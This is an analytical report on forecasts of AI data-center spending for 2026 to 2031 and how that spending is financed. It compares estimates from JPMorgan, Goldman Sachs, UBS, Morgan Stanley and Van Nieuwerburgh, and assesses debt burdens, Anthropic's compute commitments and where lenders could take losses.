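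Goldman Sachs's baseline estimate is roughly $7.6 trillion of capex from 2026 to 2031, covering chips, networks, cooling, buildings and power. In June 2026 it also forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would spend $5.3 trillion between their 2025 and 2030 fiscal years, WDEZ (2026) reported. A few months earlier, its forecast for the same companies and years was $4.5 trillion.

According to investingLive, UBS forecast in its midyear note that AI-related capex would be about $820 billion in 2026 and $990 billion in 2027, and thought both figures could turn out too low. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.9 trillion through 2028 dates from 2025, though the bank repeated it in *AI Is Now a Macro Variable*.

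| Forecast | Period | Geography | Scope | Total | Average per year | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | 2027–2031 | Probably worldwide | 151 gigawatts of AI data centers | $7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 59% |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | Through 2030 | Worldwide | AI infrastructure | $5.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 75% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2025–2032 | United States | 183 gigawatts, plus work on later projects | $10.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 70–80% of buildings and power only |
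| Goldman Sachs, baseline | 2026–2031 | Probably worldwide | AI infrastructure | $7.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion | No estimate |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Fiscal 2025–2030 | Worldwide | All capex of four hyperscalers | $5.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | No estimate |
| UBS | 2026–2027 | Probably worldwide | AI-related capex | $1.8 trillion | $0.9 trillion | No estimate |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025–2028 | Worldwide | Data centers | $2.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 40% |

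### Differences in what the forecasts count

Goldman's $7.6 trillion forecast, which includes 2026, is almost identical to JPMorgan's for the same six years. JPMorgan's $7 trillion leaves out 2026, and adding the roughly $700 billion the bank implies for that year brings its total to $7.7 trillion.

The banks' forecasts for individual years appear further apart. Goldman's November outlook put global AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, each about $400 billion more than JPMorgan's figure. Both banks expect spending to rise by about $700 billion in 2027, so they differ mainly on the level in 2026. JPMorgan's figure for that year is lower than the $791 billion that analysts expected the hyperscalers alone to spend, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*. JPMorgan's figure must therefore exclude some of the hyperscalers' capex, presumably the part that has little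 to do with AI.

Goldman's own figures are harder to reconcile with each other. If companies invest $2.9 trillion in 2026 and 2027, only $4.7 trillion of Goldman's $7.6 trillion baseline is left for the next four years, or about $1.2 trillion a year, down from $1.8 trillion in 2027. Unless Goldman expects such a fall, the baseline is either out of date or uses a narrower definition.

Different definitions also explain much of the gap between JPMorgan's and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates. JPMorgan's $7 trillion, as the press described it, is the cost of the capacity that companies build within its five-year period. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at his figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. The other $2.8 trillion in his estimate is spending before the end of 2032 on a further 118 gigawatts that they would finish later.

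Van Nieuwerburgh counts only the United States, so adjusting for geography widens the gap between the forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimated AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion globally and just under $600 billion in the US, or roughly 60 percent. Applying that share to JPMorgan's forecast gives $4.2 trillion for the US, or $840 billion a year. Removing the later projects and about $1 trillion of spending in 2025 and 2026 from Van Nieuwerburgh's total leaves roughly $6.5 trillion over six years, or $1.1 trillion a year. He still expects about 30 percent more spending a year in the US than JPMorgan does, and the main reason seems to be that they disagree about how much companies will build.

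### Demand

Forecasts for 2027 rose during 2026, so some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts were made at different times. UBS expected AI capex to grow by only 21 percent in 2027, but it made that forecast in June, before several hyperscalers raised their spending plans. In September, Goldman strategists led by Ryan Hammond expected the five US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, $100 billion more than the average Wall Street forecast, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

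Timing doesn't explain all the differences between the forecasts, because the London research firm Entext expects hyperscalers' capex to grow only about 25 percent in 2027. From $800 billion in 2026, that would bring it to $1 trillion, $200 billion less than Goldman expects.

Forecasters also disagree about how much revenue would justify the spending. Hammond's team at Goldman calculated that the hyperscalers would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even. JPMorgan's November 2025 figure of $650 billion a year is more than twice as high, but it covered the whole industry and included a 10 percent return. If Goldman's lower target is realistic, companies have more reason to keep building after 2027, although neither figure is a forecast of what customers will pay.

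### Power supply

Companies would have to complete about 30 gigawatts a year to build JPMorgan's 151 gigawatts. The property services company JLL expects the world's data center capacity to grow much less, from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). That increase of 97 gigawatts covers data centers of every kind and would cost about $4.5 trillion at JPMorgan's figure of $46 billion per gigawatt.

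JPMorgan's November 2025 forecast, the closest in time to JLL's, is 122 gigawatts for 2026 to 2030, about a quarter more than JLL's 97. Part of this gap may come from differences in what they measure. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, the site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers use. If JLL counts only the power for computers and JPMorgan counts the whole site, JLL's forecast would be 116 gigawatts on JPMorgan's measure. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast is much higher than JLL's on either measure. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the US alone, although he allows them two more years.

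Bank of America analysts projected that electricity demand from data centers would exceed US utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030 (reported in Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). The analysts expected developers to rely more on their own gas generators and batteries.

A shortage of grid power could lower or raise the need for debt. Projects that can't get electricity will not need construction loans. But if developers build their own power plants at an added cost of, say, $2 billion per gigawatt, JPMorgan's 151 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion more.

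### Cost per gigawatt

At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, JPMorgan's 151 gigawatts would cost $6.2 trillion, or $0.8 trillion less than the bank expects. If companies still put in $2.9 trillion of their own money, they would need $3.3 trillion of debt. Timing may explain part of the difference, since JPMorgan's period runs to 2031 and its own figure for the cost per gigawatt has risen since 2025.

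How long chips last also affects the total. Goldman lists it among the assumptions that could substantially change its $7.6 trillion baseline, along with data center complexity, the mix of chip types and how long physical bottlenecks persist. A company that owns $600 billion of chips must spend $100 billion a year to replace them if they last six years, and $150 billion a year if they last four. Two forecasters who expect the same number of gigawatts could therefore produce totals that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

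JPMorgan expects that by 2031, GPUs will require four times as much financing as power equipment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, computing equipment costs 14 times as much as the added power infrastructure. JPMorgan's ratio may be lower because it includes power plants and the electrical systems inside buildings, or because it expects companies to pay for many of their chips in cash.

### How much others expect companies to borrow

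Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast is the best comparison for JPMorgan's debt share because it breaks down the whole $2.9 trillion by source. Aigazine listed the sources as $1.4 trillion from hyperscalers' cash flow, $800 billion from private credit, $350 billion from private equity and sovereign funds, $200 billion from corporate debt and $150 billion from asset-backed securities. Private credit, corporate debt and asset-backed securities add up to $1.15 trillion of debt, or 40 percent of the total.

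A 40 percent debt share was plausible when hyperscalers could pay for most of their spending, but the forecast is now out of date. By June 2026, Morgan Stanley expected four hyperscalers to spend $700 billion that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Star's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). Adding just over $400 billion for 2025 and assuming 12 percent growth in 2028 gives a four-year total of about $3.2 trillion. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out every other company that builds data centers. If borrowing funded most of the extra spending, the debt share would be higher than 40 percent.

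Van Nieuwerburgh's range of 70 to 80 percent applies only to buildings and power equipment, which make up about a third of a campus's cost. If companies bought all the computing equipment with cash, debt would cover 22 to 26 percent of the total. Reaching JPMorgan's 59 percent would also require borrowing for about half of the computing equipment, through either loans secured on the chips or bonds sold by the companies that buy the chips.

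## What could cause losses, and who would bear them?

Lenders lose money when a borrower can't pay and the assets behind the loan sell for less than the debt. In an AI downturn, shareholders and project owners would usually lose first. Lenders to neoclouds and to projects with financially weak tenants would probably be next. Lenders to the strongest hyperscalers have the most protection, because those companies could repay their debts from advertising and ordinary software even if their AI investments did poorly.

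### The income needed to service the debt

In late October 2026, a typical investment-grade company would have paid about 5.8 percent to borrow for ten years. At that rate, interest on $4.1 trillion would be about $238 billion a year. Actual interest would be higher because many of the borrowers have weaker credit. The table applies a recent interest rate to each type of debt in JPMorgan's June forecast.

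| Type of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $2.1 trillion | 5.8%, a typical investment-grade company | $122 billion |
| Leveraged finance | $0.35 trillion | 8.41%, the average high-yield bond | $29 billion |
| Structured products | $0.3 trillion | 5.9%, recent chip loans | $18 billion |
| Alternative capital | $1.35 trillion | 6.58%, Meta's Hyperion project | $89 billion |
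| **Total** | **$4.1 trillion** | **6.3%** | **$258 billion** |

Hyperion is an unusually safe project, and private credit funds charge most borrowers more. If alternative capital cost 10 percent, the total would be about $304 billion.

Borrowers also have to repay the principal. At 6.3 percent, equal installments over 15 years would come to about $430 billion a year. If borrowers spent half the debt on chips and repaid that half over five years, annual payments would start at about $705 billion. Both figures are somewhat too high, since companies will have repaid some of the $4.1 trillion before they borrow the rest.

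Shareholders need AI to earn much more than lenders need it to. JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that a 10 percent return on $5.1 trillion of spending would require $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* (2025). At the same ratio, the $5.5 trillion forecast in June 2026 would require about $700 billion a year, and the $7 trillion forecast in November 2026 about $890 billion.

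Even $650 billion a year looks low, because a 10 percent return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion, which leaves $140 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If half of the $5.1 trillion went on chips that lasted six years, replacing them would cost about $425 billion a year. JPMorgan may have expected later chips to be much cheaper, or counted some replacements in the original spending.

AI revenue is still far below the $650 billion target but growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, about a tenth of the target. OpenAI's revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of $20 billion in November 2025 and has presumably risen a lot since.

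Google Cloud brought in another $31 billion in the third quarter, but adding that to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing, both companies record revenue, but only the customer's payment comes from outside the industry. J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that companies selling infrastructure were earning most of the money from AI.

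Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second. If it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic alone would reach an annual rate of $650 billion in early 2028. At 20 percent a quarter, it would get there at the end of 2029. The target isn't absurd, though few companies have ever grown that fast for so long.

Lenders can be repaid even if the industry misses its target. Interest of $258 billion would be about 29 percent of the operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers to have in 2027. But the hyperscalers would owe only part of the debt, and repayment of the rest would depend on particular projects and tenants.

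### Weak demand

Some customers doubt that AI is worth what they pay for it. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Anthropic's sales have risen steeply since then, so the complaints haven't yet stopped companies from buying.

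Falling prices could hurt borrowers even while usage grows. Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, Nolan reported. If a neocloud sold 20 percent more computing at prices 30 percent lower, its revenue would fall 16 percent while its debt payments stayed the same.

JPMorgan's strategists also worried that an unexpected breakthrough could leave the industry with too much capacity. If a new method let companies run the same models on half as many chips, customers might use far more AI or leave data centers idle, and lenders have no good way to predict which.

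Losses would probably be greater on leased data centers than on those hyperscalers own. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler with too much capacity may move its work out of leased buildings and into its own. It would still owe rent until the lease ended, so the landlord's lenders would be safest where the lease lasts as long as the debt.

### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

A default by a large tenant would be more sudden. Many data centers are leased to a single hyperscaler, but the hyperscalers rely heavily on a few AI developers, especially OpenAI and Anthropic.

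On 2 November 2026, the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) revealed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

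| Part of the commitments | Amount | Date of filing |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | 10 November |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 10 November |
| Promised to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | At least $276.2 billion | 2 November |
| Subject to termination rights or to conditions that someone still has to meet | About $213.8 billion | 2 November |

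*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is the source for the three cloud companies' figure, and *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) is the source for the last one. The rows overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing that it left out of the $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

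Anthropic can afford the $70.7 billion due in the first year. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the company also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). At that share, $117 billion of computing would require about $213 billion of annual revenue, roughly three times the third-quarter rate. If revenue did not grow, the commitments alone would exceed it by almost $50 billion a year.

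A shortfall at Anthropic would quickly affect its suppliers. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, equal to about 19 percent of the $578 billion of orders that Amazon's cloud business reported in the autumn. Microsoft depends less on Anthropic, which accounts for $44.9 billion, or about 7 percent, of Microsoft's orders. Both companies could absorb the loss of one customer, but they are borrowing or spending now to build capacity for Anthropic.

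Contracts that Anthropic can cancel shift risk from Anthropic to whoever built the data center. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a lender to SpaceX could count on only about $3.75 billion of that income at any time.

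Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that the chipmaker Broadcom is funding Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of debt owed by the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. If the notes pay the rent and the vehicle uses that rent to repay its debt, the guarantee will shrink as Broadcom's loan to Anthropic grows, so adding the two would overstate Broadcom's risk. Broadcom could still lose Anthropic as a customer and have to write off its loan at the same time.

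Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This protects Google, but Anthropic could lose access to the money when sales are weak and it needs the money most.

Lenders are exposed to OpenAI mainly through Oracle. If OpenAI couldn't pay for computing, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased for OpenAI. Investors in those projects would be relying on a company rated one step above junk that had just lost a major customer. An investor who bought all four of the bonds that JPMorgan expected for Oracle and OpenAI projects would be much less diversified than they appeared to be.

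### Chips and buildings that become outdated

Debt becomes riskier when it outlasts the equipment it paid for. JPMorgan expects borrowing to shift from buildings to computing hardware, 中财网 reported, so more of the debt will fund equipment that loses value fast.

Chipmakers often help smaller companies borrow to buy GPUs by guaranteeing what the chips will be worth when used, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (2026), an account of the *Financial Stability Report* that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published on 13 November 2026. Like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic, these guarantees would be weakest in a general glut, when chipmakers' sales and the value of used chips would fall together.

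Buildings can become outdated too, though more slowly. Racks in older data centers often used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while Van Nieuwerburgh found that current AI systems can draw well over 100 kilowatts and often need liquid cooling. Another jump of that size could make today's buildings expensive to upgrade. Hyperion's bonds mature 20 years after the campus opens, so the campus will probably have to house three to five generations of chips before lenders are fully repaid.

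### Late power and late chips

A data center without electricity earns nothing, but interest still accrues on its debt. If projects carrying a tenth of the $4.1 trillion opened a year late, they would owe about $26 billion in interest before receiving any rent. Contractors, tenants or reserve funds would cover some of this, depending on the contracts.

Chips could also arrive late. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and much of the production is in Taiwan. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders who expect repayment from leases could face shortfalls if the hardware doesn't arrive in time. However, delays make finished data centers scarcer and more valuable, so an investor with debt on both finished and unfinished sites might lose money on the unfinished ones while the debt on the finished ones becomes safer.

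In July, Bazilian (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* that the industry had yet to prove it could manage power connections, use its data centers, and generate cash from them. By autumn, there was much better evidence of demand than there was that power would arrive on time.

### Refinancing at higher rates

Even if its tenant pays on time, a project can get into trouble when it has to refinance at a higher interest rate. Suppose a data center earns $80 million a year after running costs, and lenders want that income to be 1.25 times the interest. That limits interest to $64 million a year, which supports a $1 billion loan at 6.4 percent. If the loan falls due when rates are 8.4 percent, the same income supports only $762 million, and the owner has to find the other $238 million or persuade the lender to wait.

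Borrowing has been getting more expensive. The ten-year Treasury yield rose above 4.5 percent in early June, according to *Financed Like Utilities* (vedanjanam, 2026), and was about 5 percent in late October. Private credit funds lend to AI-related companies for 4.7 years on average, so a typical loan from 2026 will fall due in 2031. If many developers try to refinance at once, they could push up the rates they all pay.

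The risk is greatest for developers with short construction loans and for neoclouds. It is much smaller for hyperscalers and for projects like Beacon Point that have fixed their rates for many years.

### Who loses first?

A failed data center can hurt different people depending on who owes the debt. Suppose a site cost $1 billion, of which lenders provided $850 million. The tenant leaves, no other tenant wants the site, and it sells for $600 million. The total loss is $400 million in every row of the table.

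| How the site was financed | Loss to owners | Loss to guarantor | Loss to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond from a company that can still pay | $400 million | None | None |
| Project bond without a guarantee | $150 million | None | $250 million |
| Special-purpose vehicle with a guarantee that covers all the debt | $150 million | $250 million | None |
| The same vehicle, but the guarantor fails and pays 40 percent of what it owes | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million |

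When a company borrows by issuing corporate bonds, its shareholders absorb the whole loss as long as the company survives. If it fails, lenders with claims on particular assets get the proceeds from those assets first, and ordinary bondholders share what is left. A single failed data center couldn't bankrupt Amazon, but Amazon's bondholders could lose money if many failed together.

With a project bond, the developer can abandon the project and lose only its $150 million. When a hyperscaler guarantees a vehicle, like the one that owns Hyperion, the hyperscaler bears much of the loss, even though most of the debt is not in its accounts.

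The Fed estimated that leases that haven't started yet and guarantees for data centers came to about $3 trillion. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that such commitments at seven companies had grown faster than their debt. Those companies had just over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026, so their other commitments are nearly four times as large.

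Adding the Fed's $3 trillion to JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion would count some obligations twice, because much of the promised rent will go to developers, who will use it to repay debt that JPMorgan has already counted. The Fed's figure is about three times the lease commitments Moody's found early in the year, probably because the Fed counted guarantees and more companies, though the companies have also signed many new leases since then. Still, the figure supports the Fed's conclusion that these companies could lose more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

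### How losses could reach insurers, pension funds and banks

Insurers own a lot of the safest AI debt. Most can ignore a temporary fall in its price if the borrower keeps paying. Defaults are more dangerous because insurers have little capital relative to their investments. Suppose a life insurer has $100 billion of investments and owes policyholders $92 billion, leaving $8 billion of capital. If 15 percent of its investments are AI debt and it loses a tenth of that, the loss is $1.5 billion, or 19 percent of its capital. The Fed found that life insurers' leverage was close to its historical high, so they have less capital than usual to absorb such losses.

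Pension funds mostly reach AI debt through private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues call the average private credit fund's exposure modest, at about 5 percent of its loans. But only about a fifth of the funds lend to AI-related companies. If the 5 percent is an average across all funds, those that do lend to AI companies would have about a quarter of their loans there. A pension plan invested in two or three of these funds could be much more exposed than the average suggests.

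Pension plans would probably lose more on AI-related shares than on loans to AI companies. For example, a plan might hold 10 percent of its assets in private credit and 15 percent in AI-related shares. If 5 percent of the private credit is lent to AI companies and half of that is lost, the plan loses 0.25 percent of its assets. If the shares fall by 40 percent, it loses 6 percent.

Individuals who lend through business development companies may be unable to withdraw their money quickly. The Fed reported that these funds continued to limit withdrawals and that more money was leaving than coming in. The limits keep the funds from having to sell loans quickly at low prices, but investors have to wait for their money while the value of the loans changes.

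The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). These include large technology companies and utilities, so much of the exposure is probably quite safe, but they also include developers, special-purpose vehicles and private credit funds. A loss of 5 percent would be about $50 billion, which would be painful but manageable if spread over several banks and several years.

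The larger danger is that banks, insurers and funds are all exposed to the same few tenants. A bank might lend to a developer's tenant and also to a private credit fund that lends to the developer. If the tenant fails, the bank can lose on both loans. Lenders may also be checking projects less carefully when they plan to sell the loans. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from the economists Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that this is starting to happen with data center mortgages.

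### The comparison with the telecom boom

JPMorgan's strategists wrote in November 2025 that their "biggest fear" was a repeat of the boom in telecom and fiber-optic networks, when revenue grew too slowly to justify continued investment. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic they expected almost immediately. Traffic grew, but many companies had built the same routes, and better equipment let each fiber carry far more data. Prices collapsed, and companies with large debts and few customers couldn't pay their lenders.

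The defaults came quickly once investors stopped lending. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Accounting fraud had hidden how badly WorldCom was doing, so overbuilding wasn't the only cause. Some equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their equipment, and they lost both the loans and the sales. Broadcom's notes to Anthropic carry a similar risk.

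Whether the AI boom is bigger than the dot-com boom depends on which investment is counted. Aldasoro and colleagues put US investment in data centers and chip factories at about 1 percent of economic output in mid-2025, which they considered half as large as the rise in all information technology investment during the dot-com boom. Van Nieuwerburgh counts only telecom and fiber from that period, which he puts at 0.8 percent of output a year from 1996 to 2003. He projects AI investment of 3.63 percent a year through 2032, more than four times as much. The Fed thought the pace of AI investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

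The main borrowers are much stronger this time. Many telecom companies needed new loans to survive, while the hyperscalers have large businesses that would keep earning money if AI failed. The Fed noted that their cash flow had limited how much they had to borrow, at least until this year. Customers already use and pay for most of the computing capacity that companies have built, whereas much of the telecom companies' fiber lay unused for years.

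AI debt is riskier than the debt that financed fiber networks, for two reasons. First, chips lose most of their value within a few years, while fiber lasts for decades. Those who bought fiber cheaply from bankrupt companies could wait for traffic to grow, but waiting would help buyers of chips far less. Second, AI developers' commitments are concentrated in a few large contracts, so one failure could affect many sites at once.

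The telecom comparison fits neoclouds and small developers much better than it fits Microsoft or Alphabet. These smaller companies borrow at high rates, have little other income, and depend on customers who may not renew their contracts. If AI revenue falls short, they are the borrowers most likely to default in large numbers.

### Could losses threaten the financial system?

Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risk to financial stability to be "moderate". Their strongest reason was that the companies leading the boom carried much less debt than others. JPMorgan's strategists were more optimistic in their June note. They called the hyperscalers' profitability astonishing and expected these companies to turn to their own cash or to shareholders if interest rates became unattractive, 金融界 reported. The Fed described banks as resilient, with capital close to historical highs. It also found that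 the combined debt of businesses and households was moderate.

The BIS economists made their judgment in January 2026, before much of the borrowing. By October, the Fed had counted more than $680 billion of AI-related debt sales in 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI's share of investment-grade bond sales by companies outside finance rose from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent over the same period. The hyperscalers could probably still cope with a sharp downturn, but the BIS economists' judgment is less reassuring now because it was based on how little those companies owed at the end of 2025.

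Van Nieuwerburgh worries less about how much the hyperscalers owe than about where the rest of the debt is. He argues that financing through separate vehicles makes risks more "layered, correlated, and difficult to observe". An investor may own Meta's shares, bonds from a Meta data center and part of a fund that lends to another of Meta's landlords, without seeing that all three depend on Meta.

His evidence on correlation is fairly strong. He found that when the US stock market moved by 1 percent, the shares of data center landlords moved by roughly 0.5 percent in earlier years and around 1 percent recently. These shares now follow companies outside AI as closely as those within it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* also found that AI investments had tended to rise and fall together. An investor who buys data centers for safety may therefore see them fall with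 everything else. But this evidence concerns shares, and a landlord's shares can fall a long way before its lenders lose anything.

Even so, he thinks it is "premature" to call AI infrastructure a systemic risk. People in finance have become more concerned. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87 percent of respondents named AI as an important risk, up from 50 percent in May, according to 澎湃新闻's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026). Many of them were thinking of high share prices or cyberattacks that use AI, rather than debt.

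This rough scenario of what lenders could lose assumes that companies borrow the full $4.1 trillion and that defaults are severe among the weaker borrowers. The rates are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Type of debt | Amount | Share that defaults | Loss on defaulted debt | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $2.1 trillion | 2% | 60% | $25 billion |
| Leveraged finance | $0.35 trillion | 40% | 60% | $84 billion |
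| Structured products and alternative capital | $1.65 trillion | 15% | 40% | $99 billion |
| **Total** | **$4.1 trillion** | | | **$208 billion** |

Lenders would lose about 5 percent of their money in this scenario. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13 percent in October 2026 without disrupting the financial system, but losses on debt do more damage per dollar because banks and insurers owe fixed sums to other people. The Fed found that hedge funds were using more borrowed money than at any time since its data began in 2013, Cailian Press (财联社) reported. Those funds might have to sell other investments to cover losses on AI, which would spread the damage to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

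Losses would be much larger if the hyperscalers' own credit weakened. If 10 percent of the investment-grade bonds defaulted instead of 2 percent, losses on those bonds would rise to $126 billion and total losses to about $309 billion. For that to happen, a company the size of Oracle would have to fail, along with many of its projects.

The economy could suffer even if most lenders were repaid. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, expects an AI downturn to do most of its damage through lower share prices and less construction, and considers the effect of fragile financing harder to assess. Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom* quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that the United States would "basically be in a recession" without data centers. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average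 after earlier investment booms ended, with the sharpest slowdown after the dot-com boom. A similar slowdown would also make it harder for borrowers with no connection to AI to repay their debts.
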